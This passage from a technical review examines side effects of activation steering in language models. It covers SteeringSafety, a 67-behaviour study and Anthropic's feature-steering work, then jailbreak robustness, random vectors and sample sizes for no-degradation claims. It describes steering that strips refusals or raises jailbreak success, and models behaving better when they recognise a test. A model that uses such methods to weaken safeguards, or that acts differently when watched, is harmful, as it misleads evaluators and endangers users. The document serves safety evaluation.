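Steering against toxicity or violence could do particular harm to fiction, because novels often need murderers, bigots and cruel parents. Some indirect evidence of how this might happen comes from Braun and colleagues, who found that steering Qwen 32B towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative in sentiment. If the reverse also holds, a vector that lowers toxicity could make a tragedy more cheerful.

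A test could use several dozen briefs that call for dark material, such as a killer's confession or a soldier's memory of a massacre. For each response, raters would record whether the model refused, left out the cruelty the brief asked for, or added an unrequested moral or happy ending. They would then make the usual blind comparison. A few prompts should use fiction as a cover for real instructions, such as a scene in which a chemist explains a working recipe for nerve gas. These prompts need separate scoring because the best answer keeps the scene and leaves out the recipe.

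A toxicity classifier can't measure whether creative ability has survived. It would probably score a convincing villain's speech as more toxic than a bland one, so steering that ruined the character would count as a reduction in harm.

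## What other behaviours change when one is steered?

Steering can change how a model responds to users even when its scores on facts, mathematics and writing stay the same. The model may flatter users more, refuse harmless requests, sound colder or write much longer answers. More flattery or less honesty would offset part of a safety gain, and MMLU does not measure either.

### Why one push moves several behaviours

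Later layers respond to the whole activation, including whatever steering has added to it. Suppose a later layer makes flattery more likely the further the activation lies along some direction r. Adding αv then changes the signal for flattery by

α (v · r)

which is zero only if v and r are at right angles. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the toxicity vector was v = (2, 1), and α = −1 made the text milder. If flattery depended on r = (−1, 1), then v · r would be −1, and the same push would raise the signal for flattery by 1.

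Researchers usually describe the angle between two vectors by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions nearly always have a similarity close to 0, but directions for related behaviours often overlap. A politeness vector, for example, will probably encode some caution too. Siu and colleagues hypothesise a more general reason for overlap, which is that models represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the concepts have to share dimensions.

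*Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) reports that making all its personality vectors perpendicular to one another substantially weakened the steering, so its method separates only pairs with a similarity above 0.5. Changing the layer doesn't reliably prevent interference. In *ORBIT* (2026), the vectors for the same two attributes were almost perpendicular at some layers and strongly opposed at others, so the choice of layer only determines the kind of interference.

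Some side effects need no overlap between vectors at all. A vector that lengthens answers leaves more room for examples, warnings and mistakes.

### Twenty-nine features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) was an early attempt to measure the side effects of steering, on a commercial model of the time. The researchers took 29 sparse-autoencoder features, most of them connected with social bias or politics, and varied the strength of each from −20 to 20. Steering between −5 and 5 had little effect on accuracy on MMLU or on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research, but accuracy fell sharply outside that range. The researchers called the range from −5 to 5 a "sweet spot" and looked for side effects inside it.

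Steering one feature also changed other behaviours. One feature is active in texts that discuss gender bias. Raising it from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender-bias score by 10% and its age-bias score by 13%. Steering a feature for opposition to abortion raised the share of anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while steering a feature for immigrants taking jobs changed it by only 3.9. The feature labels came from the texts in which each feature is active, so turning a feature up won't necessarily produce more of what its label describes.

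Steering other features reduced bias. Turning up one for "multiple perspectives" cut age bias by 17% and disability bias by 7% without lowering accuracy on the bias questions. A feature for neutrality lowered all nine kinds of bias the test covers, but also lowered accuracy on those questions somewhat.

The model therefore keeps its knowledge within the sweet spot, but its behaviour can still change a good deal there. In one example from the *Appendix to "Evaluating Feature Steering"* (Durmus et al., 2024), the model had to complete the sentence "I asked the nurse a question, and". The unsteered model offered several endings, using both "he" and "she". With the gender-bias feature set to 5, it offered one ending, using "she", and then explained that nursing has historically been a female profession.

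Prompting also had side effects. When the researchers told the unsteered model to hold one of five positions on abortion, its share of anti-immigration answers ranged from 16% to 51%, depending on the position. A fair comparison of steering and prompting should therefore include the side effects of both.

The study's estimates are noisy because they rest on ten sampled answers per question. The study also covers only 29 features out of millions, and opinions on abortion and immigration probably go together in the training text more than opinions on most other pairs of topics do.

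### SteeringSafety

Siu and colleagues tested a wider range of behaviours. The final version of their benchmark, published at the ICML conference in 2026, uses 18 datasets to cover nine areas: refusal, implicit bias, explicit bias, two kinds of hallucination, social behaviours, reasoning, epistemic integrity, and moral and political judgement. The two kinds of hallucination are contradicting a supplied text and inventing unsupported facts. Social behaviours include flattery, favouring a brand, posing as a person and trying to keep the user chatting. Epistemic integrity covers repeating common misconceptions and changing the meaning of a text the user only wanted reworded.

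The group tested Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. They steered each model to reduce either kind of bias, to reduce either kind of hallucination, or to stop refusing harmful requests. The last goal makes a model less safe. They didn't steer models to refuse more because earlier work had found that this leads to blanket refusal, and because their unsteered models already complied with fewer than 5% of the harmful requests.

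They compared five methods:

- DIM removes the difference-in-means direction.
- ACE removes it too, then restores the average amount found in the contrasting examples.
- CAA is contrastive activation addition.
- PCA adds the direction along which the example activations vary most.
- LAT does the same with differences between random pairs of activations, at several layers.

For each combination they computed two numbers. Effectiveness is the gain as a share of the possible gain, so a rise from 60% to 70% counts as 25%. Their measure of side effects, which they call entanglement, is

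√( (1/n) Σ (steered score − unsteered score)² )

taken over the n datasets outside the target area. Squaring stops rises and falls from cancelling out, and gives large changes more weight. If four scores change by +10, −10, 0 and 0 points, the average change is zero but the entanglement is 7.1.

The table shows entanglement in percentage points, over all models and methods. It leaves out political views, where neither direction counts as harm.

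| Area that changed | Removing refusals | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgement | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
| Epistemic integrity | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Reasoning hardly changed, so a study that checked only reasoning benchmarks would have missed nearly all of these changes. The largest changes came from removing refusals, which a safety team wouldn't do, so the figures for reducing hallucination and bias are a better guide to the side effects of steering meant to improve a model.

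Of 990 individual changes, 515 were for the worse, 343 were for the better and 132 were zero. The harmful changes tended to be larger, and account for 84% of the sum of squared changes. Some changes were far above the averages. For example, one social behaviour got worse by 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted political views by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. The figures for political views come from token probabilities, because steered Llama gave no valid answer to about two-thirds of those questions.

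For all these figures, the researchers discarded any combination of layer and steering strength that changed the model's predictions on ordinary instructions too much. Without this filter, steering against refusal or hallucination worked better, but entanglement often more than doubled.

#### Which combinations did well

Siu's group rank the combinations by effectiveness divided by entanglement. These are the best methods for each goal and model:

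| Goal | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing refusals | ACE, 6.0 | ACE, 7.9 | ACE, 9.7 |
| Reducing hallucination | CAA, 0.04 | PCA, 1.8 | ACE, 1.2 |
| Reducing bias | LAT, 7.1 | DIM, 5.6 | LAT, 8.4 |

A high ratio can come from a large gain with moderate side effects or from a tiny gain with almost none. ACE and DIM achieved more than half of the possible gain on refusal in Llama and Qwen, but no method achieved a fifth of it on bias. On Gemma, four of the five methods made hallucination worse. So for the goals a safety team would choose, no combination in the table produces a large, dependable gain with small side effects.

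Two vectors for the same goal can also have different side effects. On Llama, PCA and CAA both reduced invented facts, but PCA also reduced contradictions of a supplied text, while CAA increased them. Venkatesh and Kurapath found that vectors pointing in different directions can change a trait almost equally well, so the score on the target behaviour is a poor guide to side effects. Researchers who rebuild a vector therefore need to measure its side effects again.

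Conditional steering, which acts only on prompts that trigger a detector, usually reduced entanglement. It did worse on bias because the bias questions resembled the ordinary instructions used to set the detector, which made it switch on too often. When it was used against hallucination on Llama, the model still became more biased, less moral and more willing to answer harmful requests.

The benchmark stops every answer at 64 tokens, so it can't show changes in length. Its scores for social behaviours come from GPT-4o, whose agreement with human raters averaged a kappa of 0.71 in earlier work. Siu's group advise reading these scores as trends.

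### Steering 67 behaviours one at a time

Ong and colleagues measured how steering each behaviour in a long list affects all the others. They worked in five steps:

1. They listed 67 behaviours, including empathy, humour, writing tests for code and strictness of refusal, and built a difference-in-means vector for each from about 50 pairs of prompts. They kept a vector if it moved its own behaviour the right way, which left 52 vectors on Gemma 3 4B, 52 on Gemma 3 12B and 47 on Qwen2.5 7B.
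2. They ran each vector at five strengths, from negative to positive, on 96 prompts. This took about 128,000 answers per model.
3. An LLM judge, Gemma 4 31B, scored every answer on all 67 behaviours, nearly always from 1 to 4.
4. For each prompt, they fitted a straight line to the scores as the strength increased, then averaged the slopes over the prompts.
5. They tested whether each average slope differed from zero, and corrected for the number of tests.

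Suppose a vector for thoroughness, at strengths of −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, produces answers that score 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2 for using examples. The slope is 0.1 per unit of strength, and the total change across the range is 0.4. Ong's group report the total change. Someone who switches steering on moves only from zero to one end of the range, so they would see about half that change.

The correction is needed because each Gemma model was tested on 3,432 pairs. At the usual 5% threshold, about 170 would pass by chance even if steering had no side effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × its rank / 3,432, and accepts that result and all those before it. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the accepted results to about 5%.

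After the correction, 33% of the pairs were linked on Gemma 4B, 49% on Gemma 12B and 50% on Qwen. A typical vector changed 22 to 33 other behaviours. The median change was 0.20 to 0.25 points across the full range, but a few changes were much larger. On Gemma 4B, for example, steering the model to explain its policies more clearly raised its initiative (unrequested suggestions and next steps) by 1.09 points.

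#### Longer and terser answers

One pattern, how much the model elaborates, explains about 64% of the variance in these effects. If each vector has one number for how far it makes the model elaborate, and each behaviour has one number for how it responds to elaboration, multiplying the two roughly predicts the vector's effect on that behaviour. The pattern ranges from short, punchy answers to answers that show more initiative, give more examples and explain more background.

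Longer answers alone don't explain the pattern. A statistical model based on how much each vector lengthens answers and how strongly each score depends on length accounted for only 11% to 19% of the variance. Adjusting the scores for length didn't remove the pattern either.

Tracking elaboration would still miss many side effects. About half of the significant links were due more to other factors than to elaboration, and on the two Gemma models those factors accounted for most of the effects on the core safety behaviours. On Qwen, elaboration accounted for more of these effects.

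#### How far to trust the judge

A second judge, from a different model family, ranked the answers almost identically, with a correlation of 0.93, but the two judges could share mistakes. For each of 15 main behaviours, one of the researchers rated 20 answers without seeing the judge's scores, starting from drafts that an LLM had written. The judge's scores reached the preset correlation of 0.70 with these ratings on only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and use of analogies. The matrix is good evidence that steering changes text in many ways that LLM judges can detect. It doesn't show whether users would notice a typical change or describe it as the judge did.

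### Why similar vectors are a poor warning

On Gemma 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose its uncertainty more, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. One possible reason is that a thorough answer includes the model's doubts, while an answer focused on those doubts covers less of the subject. Among pairs of behaviours where steering either one significantly changed the other, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs like this, and further tests confirmed nearly all of them.

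This can happen because the direction that produces a behaviour can differ from the one through which later layers express it. In the invented example below, each behaviour has a steering vector v and a separate direction r that its score depends on. Steering changes a score by v · r.

| | Thoroughness, r = (1, −1) | Stated uncertainty, r = (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Steer for thoroughness, v = (1, 0) | +1 | +1 |
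| Steer for stated uncertainty, v = (0, 1) | −1 | +1 |

Each of the two steering vectors increases its own target behaviour, but their effects on each other's target behaviour have opposite signs. The vectors are at right angles, so their similarity is 0, which suggests that neither affects the other's behaviour. No other similarity value would be right either, because similarity is the same in both directions and so can't match two effects with opposite signs.

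Plain cosine similarity explained between 1% and 19% of the variance in side effects, depending on the model. The best of several refined versions explained 23%, but the best version differed by model, and researchers could identify it only by measuring the side effects first.

The same problem affects a common safety check, which treats a vector as safe if it has little similarity to the refusal vector. Across about 50 vectors per model, Ong's group found no positive correlation between this similarity and the measured effect on refusal. Their prompts were ordinary or borderline requests, so the result doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

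Overlap between two traits' vectors sometimes predicts a side effect. *PERSONA* (2026) steered a model to be more nervous. The vector for nervousness had a correlation of 0.6 with the vector for carelessness, and carelessness also rose, by 18% as much as nervousness did. But this was a single pair, picked for its strong correlation.

### Forecasting side effects

Ong's group also tried to predict side effects without steering. From 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered answers per model, they learned two things. For each behaviour, a probe finds the direction r in a later layer that best predicts the judge's score. A linear map W then estimates how a change at the steered layer will look when it reaches that later layer. The forecast for steering with v is

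(W v) · r

which, unlike cosine similarity, can differ between the two directions of a pair. It also works for behaviours that have no usable steering vector.

The forecasts were tested on behaviours left out of the tuning, and only on targets that the probes could recognise reliably. For newly steered behaviours, the correlation between the predicted and measured order of side effects was 0.35 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for plain cosine similarity. Measurement noise limited the highest achievable correlation to between 0.83 and 0.91, so most of the order remained unpredicted.

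Among the tenth of side effects it ranked largest, the method correctly predicted whether the behaviour would rise or fall in 68% of cases on Gemma 4B, 78% on Gemma 12B and 71% on Qwen. Always guessing the more common direction was right 50% to 58% of the time. Plain cosine similarity was right 66%, 75% and 67% of the time on its own top tenth, and the differences between the two methods were too small to be statistically reliable. The new method's clearer advantages are better ranking and wider coverage.

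It was less useful for finding the largest effects, since its top tenth contained only about a fifth of them. A simple average of how much each behaviour had moved under other vectors did better, but requires a large steering experiment on the same model.

### Choosing which side effects to test

Some behaviours change easily no matter which behaviour is steered. In the data from Ong and colleagues, the choice of measured behaviour alone explained 34% to 49% of the variance in the size of side effects, while the choice of steered behaviour alone explained only 5% to 15%. The same core behaviours are therefore worth measuring for every vector, including answer length, initiative, use of examples, and the social behaviours and moral judgements that changed most in SteeringSafety.

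The list also needs behaviours that would do real damage if they changed, however unlikely a change seems. For any safety vector, these include over-refusal, flattery and truthfulness. Steering towards refusal can also make a model refuse harmless requests, as it did with Phi-3 Mini. A forecast can be a reason to add a behaviour to the list, but a forecast of little change or a low similarity isn't a good reason to remove one.

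Testing for a behaviour requires prompts that could elicit it. For example, a test for flattery should include users who state a wrong opinion, and a test for tone should include users who are upset. For a vector against toxicity, a reasonable set of prompts would include angry complaints, false claims stated with confidence, harmless questions that sound dangerous, and plain requests for a short answer. Researchers should also read some steered and unsteered answers side by side, because steering may change behaviours they didn't think to test.

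Published results can suggest what to test, but they can't replace testing. The largest model in these two recent studies has 12 billion parameters. The vectors with the most side effects differed among the three models that Ong's group tested, and in SteeringSafety, steering toward the same goal shifted two models' politics in opposite directions.

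## Does the gain hold for hostile, reworded or unfamiliar prompts?

Most tests of steering use prompts that resemble those used to compute the vector. A steering vector is an average over those examples, so it may act differently on other kinds of requests, and its effect varies even among similar ones. Some users also write jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to make a model answer requests it would normally refuse. Steering that reduces harm on a standard prompt set may therefore reduce it much less in real use, or even increase it.

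### Passing two tests and failing the third

Goyal and Daumé (2026), in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, ask whether steering changes only what it should, and distinguish three kinds of specificity. General specificity means that the model stays fluent and capable. Control specificity means that closely related behaviours stay the same. Robust specificity means that those behaviours also stay the same when the prompts change, for example in an attack.

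Their main case is over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They steered four models of 2 to 8 billion parameters to answer such requests. They used 256 training examples, and included refusals of really harmful requests so that the steered models would keep refusing them. To test robustness, they combined 100 harmful requests with each of 25 existing jailbreak prompts, which gave 2,500 tests.

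The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The first row gives the unsteered model's scores, and the others give changes in percentage points. The safety scores come from Llama Guard 2, a classifier for harmful text.

| | Harmless requests answered, familiar set | Harmless requests answered, unfamiliar set | MMLU | Safety, plain harmful requests | Safety, with jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
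| Unsteered | 84% | 43% | 55% | 97% | 55% |
| Difference in means | +8 | +15 | −7 | −4 | −28 |
| Linear probe | +10 | +32 | 0 | −10 | −30 |
| Trained vector | +4 | −21 | −8 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 (probe and training combined) | +5 | +5 | +3 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalisation | +9 | +57 | −1 | −3 | −25 |

The last method removes some of the over-refusal direction's overlap with true refusal. This method and ReFT-r1 give the clearest examples of a steered model passing two tests and failing the third. MMLU scores and safety on plain requests hardly changed, but safety under jailbreaks fell by about 25 points. It fell less on the other models, by 5 to 18 points on Qwen2.5 7B, 8 to 15 on Llama 3.2 3B and 10 to 16 on Gemma 2 2B.

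Some methods did worse on the first two tests than the paper's summary suggests. Goyal and Daumé count an ability as preserved if the loss isn't statistically significant, but a seven-point loss on MMLU would exceed the widest of Raj's margins. The Gemma results can't show that steering preserved ability either, because the unsteered model scored only 29% on MMLU and zero on the mathematics test.

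Xiong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Externalities*, describe a simple picture that helps explain the pattern. Suppose a model refuses whenever a harmfulness score, w · h, exceeds a threshold. Steering shifts every score by α(w · v). In this invented example the threshold is 3 and steering lowers each score by 1:

| Request | Score before | Score after | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plainly harmful | 6 | 5 | Still refused |
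| Harmful, with a jailbreak | 3.5 | 2.5 | Now answered |
| Harmless but alarming | 3.2 | 2.2 | Now answered |
| Ordinary | 1 | 0 | Still answered |

The plainly harmful request stays well within the range that the model refuses, so a test that used only such requests would find no loss of safety. The jailbroken request is close to the harmless ones that steering is supposed to make the model answer. When Goyal and Daumé plotted real activations along the two directions of greatest variation, harmful requests with jailbreaks also lay near harmless ones. That evidence is only suggestive, because the plot shows two dimensions of a space that has thousands.

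Robustness can also fail without an attacker. In a second case, models were steered to rely on a supplied text when it contradicted what they had learned in training. On Llama 3.1 8B, this raised accuracy by 17 to 22 points, while accuracy without a text changed by −6 to +3 points. But when the text was on a related subject and didn't contain the answer, accuracy fell by 21 to 25 points, from 46%. The steered models had become more likely to use a text whether or not it was relevant.

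### Vectors built for harmless purposes

Xiong and colleagues tested two vectors that a developer might well want, both made without any harmful text. One makes a model more willing to answer, and comes from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with one reply that refuses and one that complies. The other makes a model write in JSON.

Three models received 400 harmful requests with no jailbreak. On Llama 3 8B, the compliance vector raised the attack success rate from 2% to 38.5%. On a separate set of 100 harmless prompts, it cut refusals from 2% to zero. Per hundred requests of each kind, the steered model would therefore answer two more harmless ones and 36 or 37 more harmful ones. The JSON vector did less damage but still raised the attack success rate on Llama 2 7B from zero to 11.5%.

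Steering also made existing attacks work better. One automated attack succeeded on 77% of the requests with unsteered Llama 2, 89% with the JSON vector and 95% with the compliance vector. The compliance vector also raised the success rates of two other attacks, from 10% to 20% and from 20% to 34%. Those two tests used only 50 requests each, so the increases amount to five and seven requests.

The vectors changed the models' predictions most in the first few tokens of an answer, which often determine whether the model refuses or complies. This may be why even a formatting vector can affect safety, since an answer that has to start with a curly bracket can't start with a refusal. In a preliminary test, Xiong's group reduced the damage by adding harmful prompts to the data used to build the vector. That may not be enough against jailbreaks, because Goyal and Daumé's vectors reduced robustness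 by similar amounts whether or not they were built with refusals of harmful requests.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, an audit by Li, Fastowski and colleagues, covers a wider range of vectors. They used contrastive activation addition to steer six models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, towards traits such as openness and sycophancy. They sent each model 100 harmful requests, either plain or with one of two simple jailbreak templates. Steering usually changed the attack success rate by less than 15 percentage points on plain requests, but with a template it raised the rate by as much as 57 points or lowered it by as much as 50, depending on the trait. The same vectors left MMLU and TriviaQA scores virtually unchanged.

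A trait's name did not reliably predict its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally made the models easier to jailbreak, as one might expect, but steering towards coordinating with other AI systems made them harder to jailbreak. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights also made them harder to jailbreak, and made them refuse more harmless requests. Within the Qwen family, larger models changed more, so tests on small models may understate the problem.

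#### Similarity to the refusal direction

Li's group trace these effects to overlap with the model's refusal direction, which is the difference between its mean activations on harmful and harmless requests. Under one template, a vector's cosine similarity to that direction correlated with its effect on attack success at −0.92 to −0.95 on the five largest models, but not as strongly on the smallest. Removing the overlapping part from the vectors shrank the average change in attack success by only 15% to 25% on those five models, so the overlap accounts for only a small part of the change. This may be because refusal involves several directions, as *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) also argues, or because later layers rebuild the part that was removed.

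Other groups found that similarity predicts little. It did not predict refusal in the tests by Ong's group, though those used only ordinary and borderline requests. In *The Rogue Scalpel*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025) found that the 30 sparse-autoencoder features that broke refusal on the most prompts had an average similarity of only 0.03. These results are compatible with the audit, because a vector that points strongly away from refusal is probably dangerous under attack, but one with a similarity near zero may be dangerous too.

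Most of these vectors were not designed to reduce harm. The studies therefore show that steering can weaken safeguards, but they provide less evidence about whether a vector that does reduce harm keeps working under attack. Sometimes it does. *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) reports that steering improved robustness to a jailbreak prompt. Steering with O'Brien's refusal feature lowered attack success in multi-turn conversations, but it also made the model much less capable.

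### Can a random direction break refusal?

Korznikov and colleagues found that steering a model in even a random direction can raise its compliance with harmful requests from 0% to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. Their main test steered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using 1,000 random vectors on each of 100 openly harmful requests. Each vector was half or three-quarters as long as the average activation. On average, 4.6% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers and 3.8% of Qwen2.5 7B's were harmful. Llama's rate ranged from 0.1% for sexual content to 13% for fraud.

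Incoherent answers don't explain the result, because the LLM judge was instructed to count them as safe. People checked 100 answers that the judge had labelled harmful and agreed with the label on 94. At the strength used on Llama, MMLU accuracy fell by less than 1%, so an ability benchmark would not have revealed the problem.

By contrast, the random directions that Ong and colleagues tried changed judged scores by only about 0.007 on a four-point scale. The two studies differ in steering strength, prompts and measures, and any of these could contribute to the different results.

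Steering strength affects the compliance rate. On a single request, random vectors reached 18% compliance on Llama when they were twice as long as the average activation. Sparse-autoencoder features reached 0.2% at half the average length and 1% at three-quarters. But Ong's group measure the strength of their control as a multiple of their own calibrated setting, while Korznikov's group measure theirs as a fraction of activation length, so we can't tell from those two figures alone which group steered harder.

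The prompts probably explain more. A random vector can only break a refusal if the model would otherwise have refused, and the unsteered models refused all 100 of Korznikov's requests. Only one of the six prompt sets in Ong's study concerns harm, and it consists of dual-use requests and harmless ones that sound alarming. A model has no reason to refuse a request to book a flight, so steering has no refusal to break there.

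An average score could hide some rare failures, but not all. If 4.6% of answers jumped from 1 to 4 on a scale of harmful compliance, the mean would rise by 0.14, 20 times the change Ong's group found. If harmful requests made up only a sixth of the prompts, the rise would shrink to about 0.02, and averaging over unrelated behaviours would shrink it further. Ong's group also tested only six combinations with one random seed, so they could easily have missed vectors that do damage on a few prompts.

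The two results therefore don't contradict each other. Random directions may do little to ordinary answers and still break some refusals. Both groups worked with Qwen2.5 7B, so it would be easy to test this directly by applying the same random vectors at the same length to both sets of prompts and scoring every answer both ways.

Random directions are not always harmless on ordinary text either. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered a measure of social events in stories by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at the two highest strengths. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering with a random feature cut refusals almost to zero on both safe and unsafe prompts. That study counted refusals, not harmful answers, so the steered model may have been producing nonsense.

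### One vector, many inputs

Of the 1,000 sparse-autoencoder features that Korznikov and colleagues tried on Llama, 817 broke refusal on at least one of the 100 requests. This count mostly restates the average success rate of 4.6%, because each feature had 100 chances to succeed. If every feature had succeeded 4.6% of the time, about 99% of them would have broken refusal at least once. The actual share was 82%, which shows that some features were more dangerous than others.

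The damage was also hard to predict. Steering with the most damaging feature, which represents modal verbs, made the model comply with 35 of the 100 harmful requests. A feature that made the model comply with a request in one category of harm was often little more likely than average to do so in another, so a developer can't show that a vector is safe by testing it on a handful of harmful prompts.

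Tan, Chanin and colleagues found in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) that a vector's effect differed greatly from input to input, and that on some inputs it pushed the behaviour the wrong way. Later work has found that the effect can also reverse from one prompt set to another. In Goyal and Daumé's table, the trained vector raised the share of familiar harmless requests that Llama answered by 4 points, but lowered the share of unfamiliar ones by 21. Without the added refusals in its training data, the same method raised these shares by 10 and 32 points respectively.

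The simplified model from Taimeskhanov's group shows one way steering's effect can reverse between prompts. In the earlier example, a refusal vector at a strength of 2 made "However" more likely on a prompt where "Sure" was the likely opening. On a prompt where "Sorry", "However" and "Sure" start at 50%, 40% and 10%, the same vector at the same strength lowers "However" to about 10%, because most of its probability moves to "Sorry". If "However" usually begins a careful partial answer, the vector produces more such answers to the first prompt and fewer to the second.

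One response is to vary the steering strength with the input. *AdaSteer* (2025) measures where a request lies along a direction for harmfulness. Among harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses, those closer to the harmless end need stronger steering to get an answer, so a fixed strength will be too weak for some or too strong for others.

Some apparent reversals are just noise. Suppose each of 100 prompts has a 30% chance of drawing a harmful answer, with or without steering. In a single run of each model, about 21 prompts will change from harmful to harmless by chance, and another 21 from harmless to harmful. Differences between prompt sets can be just as noisy. When Ong's group split their Gemma 4B data in half, the side effects measured on each prompt set had a correlation of 0.66 between the halves. The correlation fell to 0.28 after they subtracted each side effect's average over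 all the sets, which left only the differences between sets. As with picking hard prompts, a suspected reversal needs confirming on fresh runs.

### Reworded requests

A user who is refused can reword the request, so it matters whether steering works on every wording. Tan's group reported that, for some behaviours, reasonable changes to the prompt made a vector fail. The corrigibility vector that failed without lettered options was an extreme case.

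An average over wordings can hide the problem. Suppose researchers write ten versions of each of 100 harmful requests and get these invented results:

| | Harmful answers out of 1,000 | Requests with at least one harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 100 | 10 |
| Steered | 50 | 50 |

The unsteered model answers the same 10 harmful requests and refuses the other 90, however the user words them. Steering halves the number of harmful answers but spreads them over 50 requests, each of which the model answers for only one wording. A user who asks once is therefore less likely to get a harmful answer, but one who keeps rewording can get harmful answers to five times as many requests as before.

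A test should therefore report both columns. Someone also needs to check that each new wording still asks for the same thing, because a vaguer version may be harmless. The sample size here is 100, not 1,000, because the versions of each request are near-duplicates.

### When the model recognises a test

Models sometimes distinguish tests from real requests, and may behave better on prompts they classify as tests. Steering could therefore lower the harm score by making the model more likely to classify a prompt as a test, without changing how it responds to requests it classifies as real.

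The way researchers build vectors makes this plausible. If the harmful examples come from a benchmark and the harmless ones from ordinary conversations, the two groups differ in more than harm, because benchmark requests tend to be short and blatant, with no background. A difference-in-means vector would pick up those differences too, just as a toxicity vector can pick up informality.

Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of harmful requests when it classifies them as tests and to 40% when it doesn't. It classifies half of the benchmark's prompts as tests, but none of the prompts in ordinary use. Vector G halves both rates of harmful answers. Vector H changes neither rate, but raises the share of benchmark prompts that the model classifies as tests from 50% to 90%.

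| Harmful answers | Benchmark | Benchmark, model told it is a test | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 25% | 10% | 40% |
| Vector G | 12.5% | 5% | 20% |
| Vector H | 13% | 10% | 40% |

The two vectors look equally good on the benchmark alone. The benchmark can also make a vector look worse than it is. A vector that made the model less likely to recognise a test would raise the harm score even if it had no other effect, and researchers might discard it.

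The condition in the middle column could help separate the two explanations. If every prompt states that it is a test, steering can hardly increase the model's recognition of tests, so any remaining fall in harmful answers must have another cause. Harmful answers will be rarer in this condition, so the comparison needs more prompts.

The right-hand column requires realistic requests. Researchers can write each harmful request in two versions, one in the style of a benchmark and one inside a believable conversation. Raters should check that both versions ask for equally harmful help before researchers run them with and without steering. If steering reduces harm only in the benchmark version, recognition of the benchmark is a likely cause.

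Measuring whether the model recognises that it is being tested also helps. An LLM judge can look for remarks about testing in the model's written reasoning, but it will miss recognition that the model doesn't mention. A probe on the activations might catch those cases. But if the steering vector overlaps with the probe's direction, steering shifts the probe's reading whether or not the model has recognised a test. The researcher therefore has to check the probe on steered runs, using some prompts that announce a test and others that look like ordinary use.

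## How much data does a claim of no degradation need?

Many of the studies described so far report that steering left some ability or safeguard unchanged, but failing to find a significant loss is not enough to show this. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which deals with models shrunk to use fewer computing resources, warns that "Detection is not certification". The amount of data needed to support such a claim depends mainly on the margin (the largest loss that would count as negligible) and on how many answers steering changes.

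### A loss of two points

Suppose a steered and an unsteered model answer the same 500 questions. Steering turns 30 right answers wrong (6%) and 20 wrong answers right (4%), a net loss of two points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for language-model tests, recommends working with the difference on each question instead of the two overall scores. If l is the share of answers lost and g the share gained, the standard error of the net loss is

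√( (l + g − (l − g)²) / n )

which is about 1.4 points here. The 95% confidence interval is the net loss plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, so it runs from a loss of 4.8 points to a gain of 0.8. Because the interval includes zero, the researcher can truthfully report no significant difference. But it also includes a loss of four points, so the data don't rule that out.

Written as a formula, the non-inferiority test with a margin of m requires that

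(l − g) + 1.96 × standard error < m

This model would fail with a margin of three points and pass with five.

Only the 50 changed answers are evidence about which model is better. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) bases its test for compressed models on such changes. It points out that if both models score about 50% and a tenth of the answers change, ignoring the pairing makes the standard error about 2.2 times too large.

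Kübler's group also report a real case in which a loss was statistically significant but small enough to pass. One compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.79 points below the original on 25,282 questions, with a standard error of 0.19. The model almost certainly got worse, but the confidence interval for the loss is 0.4 to 1.2 points, so it would pass a test with a two-point margin.

*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) tested whether a form of fine-tuning kept accuracy within five points of the original. The interval for the loss extended to 5.31 points, just past the limit. The paper calls the loss small but reports that the model failed the test.

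### The number of questions

The number of questions needed for a non-inferiority test is roughly

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × c / (m − d)²

Here c is the share of answers that change in either direction, m is the margin and d is the true loss. In a one-sided 5% test, z₁ is 1.645, and steering whose true loss equals the margin has a 5% chance of passing. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84, which gives steering with a true loss of d an 80% chance of passing. If 10% of answers change and there is no true loss, showing that the loss is below two points takes

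(1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.10 / 0.02² ≈ 1,550 questions

| Margin | Questions needed if there is no true loss | Questions needed if the true loss is 1 point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 6,180 | No number is enough |
| 2 points | 1,550 | 6,180 |
| 3 points | 690 | 1,550 |
| 5 points | 250 | 390 |

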